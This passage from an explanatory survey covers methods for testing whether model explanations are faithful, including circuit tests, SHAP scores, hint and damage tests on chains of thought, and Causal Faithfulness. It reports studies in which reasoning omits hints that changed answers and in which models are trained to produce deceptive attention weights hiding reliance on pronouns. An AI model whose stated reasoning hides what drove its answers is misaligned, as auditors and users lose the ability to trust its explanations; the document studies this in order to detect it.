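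- If the explanation treats two values of a component as meaning the same thing, swapping one for the other must not hurt performance.
- If the explanation calls a component irrelevant, any value that it takes in normal text must do as a replacement.

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. One circuit of just 12 nodes and 9 connections determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron is active at either kind of opening quotation mark, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

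To scrub this explanation, an experimenter would start at the output and work backwards. The first neuron is supposed to register only that there is an opening mark, so its values at single and double marks should be interchangeable. The experimenter would replace the second neuron's value only with its value at another mark of the same type. Each component outside the circuit would get its value from a separately drawn random piece of code. If the model still closes strings correctly, the explanation passes the test, and any loss in performance measures how much the explanation missed.

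Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. They tested something close to the first condition by allowing each node only two possible values, which worked for only some tasks. One neuron in another circuit takes three meaningful values, for code outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so reducing it to two destroys information that the model uses. The second condition was much harder to satisfy than a test that fixes irrelevant nodes at their average value. They used the easier test and gave several reasons for doing so.

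The usual objection to replacing nodes with their averages is that it can put the model in a state it never meets in training. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the nodes that the explanation calls irrelevant, and that unfamiliar states should lower a circuit's score far more often than they raise it. An average can also hide variation that the model needs. To check for this, they replaced the circuit's nodes with averages and left the rest of the model intact, which badly damaged performance. They also prefer averages to patching between paired prompts. In one of their tasks, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them never disturbs the part of the model that tracks the name, and the resulting circuit leaves that part out.

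The last reason is convincing, but the results of Geng and colleagues weaken the first. In the ordinary models they studied, circuits clearly depended on parts of the model outside them, though circuits in weight-sparse models may do so less. Even if unfamiliar states nearly always lower the score, they may lower it more for a good circuit than for a bad one. Mean replacement is therefore a reasonable way to check that a circuit meets a certain standard, but using it to choose between two circuits is riskier.

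Gao and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on replacement values. Their circuit for closing nested lists estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal over all the tokens so far. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The intact model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. When an explanation correctly predicts behavior on new inputs that few people would have predicted without it, that is good evidence for the step the prediction depends on, but it doesn't test the other steps in the circuit.

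### Several circuits can pass the same test

An explanation that passes a strict test may not be the only one that would. According to Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for some toy networks and found that different circuits, different readings of the same circuit, and different ways of matching a network to an algorithm could all meet the field's criteria at once. The tiny network with two copies of its input is a simple example, because either copy is a perfectly faithful circuit.

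Interchange interventions have a version of the same problem. The experimenter has to specify which internal values correspond to the algorithm's variable, and often trains a mapping to find them. A flexible enough mapping can do part of the computation itself, and the experimenter will then attribute to the model an algorithm that is partly in the mapping. The trained direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz examined is a mild example, because it changed the answer through a pathway that an ordinary patch of the same vector hardly used. Using a simple mapping, testing on new inputs and running a control with random weights all make this error less likely.

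When two studies find different circuits for one behaviour, it isn't clear whether the model has two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in which the model sees A B C D, some other tokens, and then A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four bands of token frequency and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times in each of these five conditions on each of five models, which had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

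The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. Much of the difference probably comes from the search, because three runs in the same band gave different circuits too. When a model has two routes that do the same job, ACDC can delete either, and small differences between prompts determine which one it keeps. The diagrams alone are therefore poor evidence that the models handle rare and common words differently, and three other results count against that conclusion. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Internal values from a run with rare tokens could replace those from a run with common tokens.

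A null result like this is informative only if the test can detect a real difference, and Makou and colleagues also checked that it could. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The same analysis correctly detected two mechanisms in these models. Their main conclusion still applies only to whole components, since rare and common tokens might use different features inside the same head. The transfer test could also have missed advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They replicated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, but without all the follow-up tests.

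They advise running the search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. It would also help to say that a circuit "is sufficient for copying" rather than that it "is how the model copies", because only the first claim can be true of 75 circuits at once.

### Importance scores for single features

A single feature can also hold information that the model doesn't use. Sparse autoencoders produce tens of thousands of features for one layer, far too many to test one by one, so researchers would like a score that is quick to compute and identifies the features that matter. Such a score would not measure whether a feature's written label is accurate.

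Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested one such score, SHAP. It divides a model's output among its inputs by averaging what each input adds over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, a linear one and a small neural network, on 32,768 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small to predict whether a film review is positive. They then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probes' predictions.

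The causal test used 116 features that were active in at least 5% of reviews and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe. It steered each feature by adding a fixed amount to its activation, then measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows how well each score's ranking of the features matched the measured effects.

| Score | Match with size of effect | Match with direction of effect |
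|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

Only the values 0.256, 0.279 and 0.410 are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP therefore gives a weak indication of how much a feature matters and no indication of the direction of its effect. SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another much better on the neural-network probe, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. This is another reason not to treat agreement between methods as evidence that they are right.

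The result for direction says less about SHAP than it seems to. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's score over 2,000 reviews. For a linear probe, this average is

$$
\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - b_j)
$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight for feature *j*, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average activation in those 2,000 reviews and $b_j$ is its average in 100 reviews that serve as a baseline. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in the bracket is mostly chance, and so is its sign. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.31. With a baseline of 0.30 its score is 0.02, and with a baseline of 0.32 it is −0.02. The probe's own weights keep their signs, which would explain why they did better on direction. SHAP scores for single reviews also did better than the averages. Among features active in the review, their correlation with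 the direction of the effect was 0.144 for the linear probe, against −0.311 for the averaged scores, but 0.144 is still low.

The match with the size of the effects is more informative. SHAP scores are exact for a linear probe, but they explain the probe, not GPT-2. The probe learned to predict sentiment from whatever features carry the information, including any that GPT-2 ignores when it chooses its next word. An exact explanation of a probe can therefore be a poor explanation of the model it reads from. Similarly, the probes in the digit task could read a quotient from a token even though the answer positions did not take it from that token.

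Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 pairs of sentences to create known changes. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, the SHAP scores were fairly good at picking out the features whose activation had changed (0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted the only sentiment word, the scores were barely better than chance (0.52), although GPT-2's output usually shifted in the expected direction. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each only slightly. If so, testing features one at a time could find no important feature even when the features together produce the whole effect.

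The evidence comes from one layer of one small model on one task, and the positive results are fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeatedly drew 20 features at random instead of testing all 116, no correlation remained significant after correction. Anyone who uses SHAP scores to choose features to study should therefore also steer a sample of the low-scoring ones, because a weak ranking will leave important features near the bottom.

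## Testing explanations written in words

Before testing a written explanation, an experimenter has to interpret it as a claim about the model, because it doesn't list words or components to remove. The interpretation depends on who wrote the explanation and when.

### What each kind of text claims

Suppose a chat model answers that a film review is positive. When someone asks why, it replies, "The praise for the acting outweighs the complaint about the plot." Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation. The model gave the explanation after computing its answer, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. It is faithful only if it correctly describes how the model computed the answer.

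A model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Companies train reasoning models to do this at length. Each sentence becomes part of the input for what the model writes next, so the text can affect the answer. A faithful chain of thought must meet two independent requirements: the answer must depend on the steps as written, and the steps must include anything else that strongly influenced the answer.

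A language model may write a description of a feature inside another model, such as "active on words of praise". The description applies to every input, not just to one answer. To be faithful, it has to predict when the feature is active. If people also take it to explain what the feature does, it has to predict how the output changes when someone changes the feature.

### Adding a hint

The hint test, introduced by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, checks whether a chain of thought leaves out something that changed the answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates it with a question about 3! (1 × 2 × 3), with 3 and 6 as possible answers. Without a hint, the model works out that the answer is 6. When the prompt suggests 3, the model writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3. The suggestion changed the answer, but the model's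 reasoning contains only arithmetic and doesn't mention the suggestion.

The test has four steps.

1. Record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question.
2. Add a hint that favours a different answer, and run the model again.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning cites the hint.

Suppose the model switches to the hinted answer on 60 of 200 questions and its reasoning cites the hint in 12 of those cases, or 20%. The experimenter should also try a neutral sentence of similar length, because any added text can change an answer. If the neutral sentence produces the same switch on 6 questions, about a tenth of the 60 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, and reasoning that omits the hint would be accurate in those cases.

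Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model may not recognise the hint as a hint, in which case we shouldn't expect the text to mention it. Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that it influenced the answer either, since the model may mention it only to compare it with an answer it has already reached. The test also provides no information about questions where the answer stays the same.

*Lie to Me* (2026) applies the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint, adapted from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. One cites a Stanford professor's opinion, another claims the automatic grader expects a particular letter, and a third presents the answer as leaked from the answer key. For each question, all six hints point to the same wrong answer, so differences in results between hints can't be due to some wrong answers being more tempting than others. But some of the wording has changed since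 the earlier study. For example, the leaked-answer hint now tells the model to use the information. An explicit instruction may be harder to overlook than a bare fact, so the two studies' rates for this hint aren't directly comparable.

Another of the six reorders the options so that the hinted answer is always option A. If the model receives each question separately, it cannot detect this pattern, so an explanation that omits the pattern would be weak evidence of unfaithfulness.

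### Editing the input

Atanasova and colleagues (2023) designed a similar test for post-hoc explanations. The experimenter inserts a word or two into the input. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, the explanation fails.

Suppose the experimenter changes the film review to "The plot is thin, but the acting is supposedly superb." The model now classifies it as negative and outputs the explanation "The reviewer finds the plot thin." This explanation fails the test because it leaves out "supposedly". It may still be accurate, because the complaint about the plot could be what makes the output negative once "supposedly" has weakened the praise. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can shift the model's focus to other parts of the input.

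A model can also easily pass the test without giving faithful explanations. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) note that a model which repeats the whole input in every explanation will always mention the edit. An explanation also passes by default when the edit doesn't change the answer. This happened on between 10% and 70% of inputs in their experiments with chat models, a rate that measures how stable the model is rather than how faithful its explanations are.

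Atanasova and colleagues also tried a version of the sufficiency test. They turned the model's stated reason into a new input and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. Up to 14% of explanations failed on one dataset and up to 40% on another. Each dataset needed its own handwritten rules for building the inputs, so the difference between datasets may come from the rules.

### Damaging the written reasoning

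Hints and edits change the question. To find out whether the answer depends on a chain of thought, the experimenter can change the chain itself. Lanham and colleagues (2023) proposed four ways to do this:

- cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer (early answering);
- insert a mistake and let the model continue from there (adding mistakes);
- reword the beginning and let the model continue (paraphrasing);
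- replace all of the reasoning with dots (filler tokens).

If the model's answer depends on its written reasoning, the answer should change under every treatment except paraphrasing, which keeps the meaning. Suppose the model writes "1 × 2 × 3 = 6" and the experimenter changes the 6 to an 8. If the model still answers 6, its answer didn't depend on the written result.

That shows the model didn't need the written reasoning to reach its answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was false. The model still has the question as input, so it may repeat the calculation internally, as the text describes. It may also detect the mistake and correct it. Parcalabescu and Frank add that written reasoning only slightly improved performance in the study by Lanham and colleagues, so the models could often answer from the question alone. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because half a sentence or a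 row of dots may disrupt the model simply by being an unusual input.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the experimenter can work out what answer should follow from a change to the model's text. The model first writes an intermediate structure from which a fixed program can calculate the decision. Suppose this is a checklist of three conditions for a loan, and the rule is to approve if at least two are met. The model ticks two conditions and approves the loan. The experimenter then removes one tick, so that the correct decision under the rule is to refuse. The model passes only if its decision matches the checklist both before and after the change, and its score is the share of cases that it passes. The second match is needed because the model could have reached its first decision directly from the application, without using the checklist. The method works like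 an interchange intervention on text, but it applies only to tasks where a program can calculate the answer from what the model wrote.

### Consistency between outputs, or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank ran the early tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows the percentage of explanations from four of the models that passed each test on e-SNLI. The first test applies to post-hoc explanations and the others to chains of thought.

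| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the input | 65 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| Adding a hint | 1 | 38 | 1 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | 58 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 99 | 100 |

GPT-2 looks perfectly faithful on two tests and completely unfaithful on three because its answers didn't change, whatever the experimenters did. An unchanged answer counts as a pass when they add a hint or paraphrase, and as a failure when they damage the reasoning. The table is now mainly of historical interest, and even for these models it shows little about reasoning. None of the 11 models got more than 42% right on this three-choice task after writing a chain of thought, so they may have been close to guessing.

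Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that such tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. The tests don't examine how the model computed the answer or the explanation. A model could produce the two through separate internal pathways and they could still agree, so consistency may be necessary for faithfulness but is not sufficient.

An explanation that passes a hint test has survived one attempt to refute it, but its account of the computation may still be wrong. Failing the test can show that an explanation is false, even without access to the model's internals. Suppose an explanation says that the model chose 3 purely by arithmetic. If removing only the suggestion reliably changes the answer to 6, that claim is false. Researchers can show this for a commercial model whose weights they can't inspect.

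The objection also fits tests of post-hoc explanations better than tests of chains of thought. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so comparing the two is a comparison of outputs. A chain of thought is an intermediate step that the model processes before it answers, so changing it is an intervention on part of the computation.

### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) challenge how researchers interpret the hint test. They ran it on three chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and gemma-3-4b-it) and three sets of multi-step reasoning questions. The hint was a professor's opinion, a line of metadata, or black squares next to the suggested answer. In every combination, at least 80% of the answers that switched came with reasoning that didn't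 mention the hint. For metadata and black squares, the figure was close to 100%. Another language model was used to label mentions of the hint, and its labels matched human labels only 80% of the time, so small differences between these rates mean little.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of this reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text has to leave out most of what influenced the answer.

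They applied other tests to the chains that had failed. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. They also trained the model to unlearn one step of its reasoning and checked whether its direct answer changed. By this test, at least half of the chains from Llama-3.2-3B were faithful in every setting. The test is lenient because a chain passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer, which gives longer chains more chances to pass. It also covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without written reasoning. For gemma-3-4b-it, the pattern was reversed, with more passes when dots replaced the reasoning and fewer after unlearning.

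They then sampled up to 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. If *n* samples switch to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, then for one question

$$
\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}
$$

If 2 of 10 sampled chains mention the hint, the probability of drawing at least one that mentions it is 0.20 with one chain and 0.78 with five. With the professor's hint and 16 chains, this probability reached almost 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Drawing more chains made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints.

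Any mention rate above zero produces a rise as more chains are sampled, though Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence of incompleteness. If every question had the same rate, about 13% per chain would reach almost 0.9 with 16 chains. The results for the other hints could be flat because their mention rates were close to zero. Sampling more chains doesn't make any one chain longer, so the experiment also doesn't show that a tight limit on length causes the omissions. Someone who reads a single chain needs the figure for *k* = 1.

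Zaman and Srivastava's third argument is stronger. In a causal mediation analysis, an experimenter takes the reasoning the model wrote with the hint and inserts it after the question without the hint. If the answer still moves towards the hinted one, the hint worked partly through the text. They found such effects even when the text never mentioned the hint. This is good evidence against the claim that the model had already settled on its answer and the reasoning had no effect on it.

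However, passing the mediation test shows that the answer depends on the text, not that the text states the main reasons for the answer. In the courtroom example, a defendant's postcode could bias how the model describes the earlier convictions, and that description could then determine the score. The reasoning would pass the mediation test, but the judge still wouldn't learn about the postcode. The hint test is still a fair test of whether the text states the main reasons.

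### Newer tests on reasoning models

Zaman and Srivastava report that their findings extend to larger models and to reasoning models. They also cite Chua and Evans (2025), who found that models trained to reason for longer did better on the hint test. The rates of 80% and above for small chat models may therefore not hold for reasoning models, and would need to be measured again.

*Thought Branches* (2025) looks for where in the reasoning an unmentioned hint takes effect. The experimenter restarts the model after different sentences in its reasoning and samples many continuations from each point. Suppose 30% of continuations reach the hinted answer after the fourth sentence, 35% after the fifth and 80% after the sixth. The sixth sentence then did most to settle the answer. If the percentage instead rose gradually, the hint would have biased the reasoning throughout, and a reader would find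 no single faulty step. This method gives more detail than a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, but it requires many runs for every question.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts the hint into the model's reasoning instead of the question. One inserted fragment tells the model to leave out Einstein because it hates humans, and a milder one because pseudo-scientific groups have adopted his name. The experimenters check whether the output follows the fragment and whether the model then mentions the fragment's influence. As the title indicates, the fragments affected the outputs but the models didn't acknowledge it, so their later explanations were unfaithful. The milder fragments are the fairer test, since a model may avoid repeating hateful statements even if it can describe its own computation accurately. The model didn't write either kind of fragment, so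 the result may not apply to reasoning it produced itself.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies internal features that are active both when the model answers directly and when it writes its reasoning. It then removes them from the direct run and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. A large fall suggests that the answer depends on concepts that also appear in the reasoning, but we need to compare it with the fall from removing the same number of random features that were active in the direct run. Some of the shared features may also represent something general, such as the prompt being a multiple-choice question. Removing those could cause a large fall without confirming any of the stated reasoning.

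### Causal Faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP scores to compare how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. Yeo and colleagues developed this idea into Causal Faithfulness, first posted in 2024, which uses activation patching and compares the contributions of layers as well as words.

1. Run the model on the original input and record its answer and explanation.
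2. Replace a few words so that the correct answer changes, for instance "superb" with "dreadful", and run the model on the altered input.
3. Copy the internal vector at one position and layer from the original run into the altered run. Record how much this raises the probability of the original answer.
4. Repeat this for every later position and every layer, which gives a table of effects on the answer, $C_a$.
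5. Do the same for the words of the explanation and average over them, which gives a second table, $C_e$.
6. Compare the two tables by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the effects have the same proportions everywhere:

$$
\text{CaF} = \frac{C_a \cdot C_e}{\lVert C_a \rVert\, \lVert C_e \rVert}
$$

Here is an invented example with two positions and two layers.

| Effect on | "superb", early layer | "superb", late layer | Full stop, early layer | Full stop, late layer | CaF |
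|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| Explanation A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Explanation B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.54 |

Explanation A gets a perfect score even though all its effects are half as large, because the measure doesn't depend on overall size. Explanation B draws mainly on a different part of the computation.

Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of Gemma 2 on three tasks, with 100 examples per task. Each cell of the table lists the score of the model before instruction tuning, then the score of the chat version.

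| Model | Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | Inference (e-SNLI) | Illogical statements (ComVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.13 / 0.25 | 0.08 / 0.11 | −0.06 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 / 0.39 | 0.26 / 0.41 | 0.24 / 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.51 |

The chat version scores higher in all nine comparisons, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that this training tends to make explanations more faithful. But they gave the other versions three worked examples in the prompt and the chat versions none, so the prompts may account for some of the difference. It's also hard to judge whether 0.4 is a good score. Pairing each answer with the model's explanation of a different answer to the same question would provide a baseline.

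The measure's main weakness is that it doesn't take into account what the explanation means. "The superb acting makes this a positive review" and "The superb acting makes this a negative review" could draw on the same words and layers and get similar scores, though at most one is true. A true explanation could also score badly, because writing a sentence requires information about grammar and about the request for an explanation, which the answer may not need. A high score therefore shows that the answer and explanation draw on similar parts of the computation, which is some evidence of faithfulness but doesn't confirm what the explanation says.

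Yeo and colleagues prefer patching to SHAP because SHAP runs the model on unnatural inputs with many words missing. They also report that patching ranked the replaced words above the rest of the statement in nearly 95% of cases, whereas SHAP did so for only 12% of the altered statements. That comparison favours patching, since the two runs that patching compares differ only because of the replaced words, and it will tend to find its largest effects there. Patching also requires a replacement with the same number of tokens as the original, and it can't assess anything that comes before the replaced words.

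### Testing the tests on edited models

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, also by Zaman and Srivastava, tests measures on edited models. In one task, the experimenters edit one copy of a model to encode the false claim that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy to encode the false claim that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer that she isn't a singer, but for different reasons, so a good measure should give "She is a researcher" a higher score than "She is a lawyer" as an explanation of the first copy's answer. A measure that scored at random would be right half the time.

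The best measure varied with the task and the model, but replacing the reasoning with dots was the most reliable overall. Measures of how much the answer's probability changes generally did better than measures of only whether the answer changes, though they were also more sensitive to noise.

The ranking of the measures wasn't stable. In the first version of the study, from February 2025, paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, and no measure did significantly better than chance on questions that need several steps. On simple facts, the dots measure picked the right explanation 82.4% of the time for one model (Qwen 2.5 7B) but only 28.0% for another (Gemma 2 9B), where it usually scored the wrong one higher. The first version also counted a tie between two explanations as an error, while the published version counts it as half a point. Measures with only two possible scores often give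 both explanations the same score, so counting ties as errors made these measures look far worse than chance when they were mostly uninformative.

The known answers are also less certain than they seem. In the main experiments, the experimenters stated the false fact in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights, and they wrote the explanations themselves. They checked the edits by testing whether the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. In the first version, it nearly always did for simple facts but less than half the time for analogies. A measure may therefore fail on analogies because the known answers are wrong.

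Like the measures for highlights, the hint or damage test is therefore worth trying on a case with a known cause before relying on it for a new model and task.

### Descriptions of internal features

The usual test of a feature description checks only how well it predicts when the feature is active. Heap and colleagues applied this test to trained and random transformers. A test of the description "active on words of praise" should include difficult cases, such as sarcastic praise, praise for food instead of films, and positive reviews that contain no word of praise. If the test uses only film reviews with strong praise and texts on unrelated subjects, the description may pass even if the feature responds to any mention of films.

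Passing this test doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output. Suppose a feature is active on titles such as "Dr" and "Professor" and makes a surname more likely as the next word. The description "titles before a name" predicts the activations perfectly, but increasing the feature makes the model write more surnames rather than more titles. A feature can also be active without affecting the output at all, like the readable but unused quotient in the digit task.

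A claim about the feature's effect needs a separate test. The experimenter writes down what should change in the output, then raises and lowers the feature within its normal range on new prompts. As a control, they change random features from the same layer by a similar amount. Because the experimenter may see the expected effect in ambiguous text, a judge who doesn't know which feature changed can try to match each set of outputs to one of ten descriptions. If the judge is right for 18 of 40 features, when guessing would give about 4, the descriptions contain information about effects, but many individual descriptions may still be wrong.

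The two tests can also differ in the other direction. A description such as "makes the text more formal" may predict the effect of raising a feature without indicating which inputs activate it. That is enough for steering the model's style. But to explain why the model wrote a particular formal letter, an experimenter must also show that the feature was active in that run and that removing it makes the letter less formal.

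## What human judgement of an explanation can show

People can't see whether an explanation is faithful, but researchers can measure whether it makes sense to people and what people manage to do with it. They commonly use four kinds of measure.

| Measure | Procedure | What a high number means |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Compare the highlighted words with words that people marked as evidence for the answer | The method picks the words that people would pick |
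| Rating | Ask people, or a language model in their place, to score the explanation | The explanation seems clear, complete and convincing |
| Forward simulation | Show people the input and the explanation, and ask them to predict the model's output | People can work out the output from the explanation |
| Performance with help | Give people a task with the model's answers and explanations, and count how often they get it right | People make better decisions with the system |

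The usual score for overlap is intersection over union, which is the number of words that both the method and people marked, divided by the number that either marked. If people mark "acting" and "superb" in the film review and the method marks "superb" and "thin", the score is 1/3. The score also depends on how many words the method marks, so a four-word highlight that includes both of the human words scores only 0.5.

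Ratings depend on what the judge knows. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rate written explanations by scoring six statements −1, 0 or 1, including that the explanation was complete and that it accurately reflected the model's decision-making. But GPT-4o received only the question, the answer choices, the model's answer and some reference explanations. It had no information about the model's computation, so it could judge only whether the explanation looked accurate.

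Some researchers replace the human judge with a formula that compares the explanation with an expert's. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) report in *LExT* that a string of unrelated phrases scored 0.88 out of 1 for similarity to a doctor's explanation of pain relief for broken ribs. They correct for this by also counting the medical terms that the two texts share, which brought the score down to 0.

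Forward simulation needs a control group that sees only the input. If people predict the output correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, they learned something about the output from the explanation. They may not have learned how the model reached it, since an explanation such as "This is a positive review because it is well written" states the output. Shailya and colleagues mention a stricter version by Chen and colleagues, in which people predict the output on altered inputs. Someone who reads that the praise for the acting outweighed the complaint about the plot should predict a negative output once the praise is removed. This version provides some evidence about faithfulness, because people only interpret the explanation, and their predictions are checked against the model's behaviour.

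### Better decisions from false explanations

If people perform better with an explanation, that is not evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Suppose the model correctly classifies 80 of 100 reviews as positive or negative. Someone who always accepts its answer gets 80 right. Someone who notices the pattern and reverses the answer whenever punctuation is highlighted gets all 100 right. The highlights are still unfaithful, because they are supposed to show which parts of the review mattered to the model, and the system chose them at random.

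Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the case is extreme, but point out that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve people's decisions. A mild correlation could easily arise by accident. For example, a method might produce tidier highlights when the model is confident, and confident answers might be right more often. People would then do better with the highlights than without them, but they might do just as well with a confidence score instead. A study of user performance should therefore include a group that sees the model's answer and its confidence but no explanation.

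An intervention would quickly show that the imagined system's explanations are unfaithful, because removing the highlighted content words would change the model's output no more, on average, than removing other content words chosen at random.

### Do plausible explanations tend to be faithful?

Two studies measured plausibility and faithfulness on the same explanations, and their results seem to conflict. Basu and Chakraborty measured plausibility by overlap with human highlights, and faithfulness by the win rate from ICE, their test of whether highlighted words preserve a prediction better than random words. For GPT-2, DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B on the inference task e-SNLI, the correlations between the two measures ran from −0.018 to 0.033, and none was significant. Yeo and colleagues found a positive correlation between GPT-4o's plausibility ratings and Causal Faithfulness, their measure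 of whether an answer and its explanation depend on the same parts of the computation. They tested six versions of Gemma 2 on e-SNLI and on a task about illogical statements, and the correlation was stronger on the second task.

The studies differ most in what they count as one data point. Basu and Chakraborty count each example, and each of their calculations uses 351 to 493 examples, all from the same model. Yeo and colleagues count each model, with its scores averaged over many examples. Both results can be true, as these invented scores show.

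| | Plausibility of three explanations | Faithfulness of the same three | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 2 and 0.17 |
| Model B | 4, 5, 6 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 5 and 0.47 |

Within each model, the correlation between plausibility and faithfulness is exactly zero, but model B has the higher average on both. Plausibility is therefore a good basis for choosing between the two models, but it doesn't help someone who has already chosen a model decide whether to believe a particular explanation.

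A third factor can also produce a correlation between models. Larger models and chat models write better prose and answer more questions correctly. GPT-4o had reference explanations for the correct answers, so it probably marked down explanations of wrong answers. Calculated from the results that Yeo and colleagues publish, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its Causal Faithfulness is 0.98 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on illogical statements. A judge that mostly rewarded correct answers would therefore have produced much the same relationship. With only six data points, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual threshold, and Yeo and colleagues urge caution because of the small sample.

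The type of explanation also matters. A highlight can overlap with human marks only if it picks the same words, but a fluent written explanation can get a high rating whatever the model computed. Causal Faithfulness also does not measure what the explanation means, which is mostly what judges respond to. The correlation may therefore reflect which models are good at both tasks more than whether convincing explanations are true.

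Noise in the scores weakens the null result, which Basu and Chakraborty call strong evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are unrelated. The highlights cover 20% of the tokens, only a few words in a typical e-SNLI input, so a single word can change the overlap or the win rate a great deal. With this many examples, the result makes a correlation above about 0.14 unlikely for these scores, but noise of this kind pushes any correlation towards zero.

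The choice of models may have had the same effect. Averaged over all examples, gradient highlights for Mistral beat random words only 50.7% of the time on this task, and those for DeepSeek 55.2%. If the highlights are barely better than chance, most of the variation in their win rates may be luck, which overlap with human marks can't predict. The comparison also left out the three models with the best attention highlights on e-SNLI. People marked words that support the correct answer, but GPT-2 gave that answer only about a third of the time.

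Researchers could resolve much of this by collecting explanations of one type from a dozen or more models, scoring each explanation for plausibility and faithfulness, and reporting the correlation within each model separately from the correlation between models. Until someone runs this experiment, there is no good evidence that a convincing explanation is more likely to be faithful than an unconvincing one from the same model.

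### Training a model to produce better-looking explanations

Developers can also train a model so that its explanations look right to people. Whether the explanations become more faithful depends on what else the training changes.

Pruthi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give little attention to words that they still relied on. The models actually produce these misleading weights, unlike the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had found, so an auditor can read them correctly from the software and still draw the wrong conclusion.

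Suppose a model sorts job applications and relies on the words "he" and "she". Its developer adds a penalty for attention to these words. The model can still use them if earlier layers copy their information to neighbouring words, which the penalty doesn't cover. The attention heat map then shades "managed" and "team", and an auditor who looks for pronouns finds nothing wrong. The auditor could find the problem by swapping "she" for "he" and checking whether the output changes.

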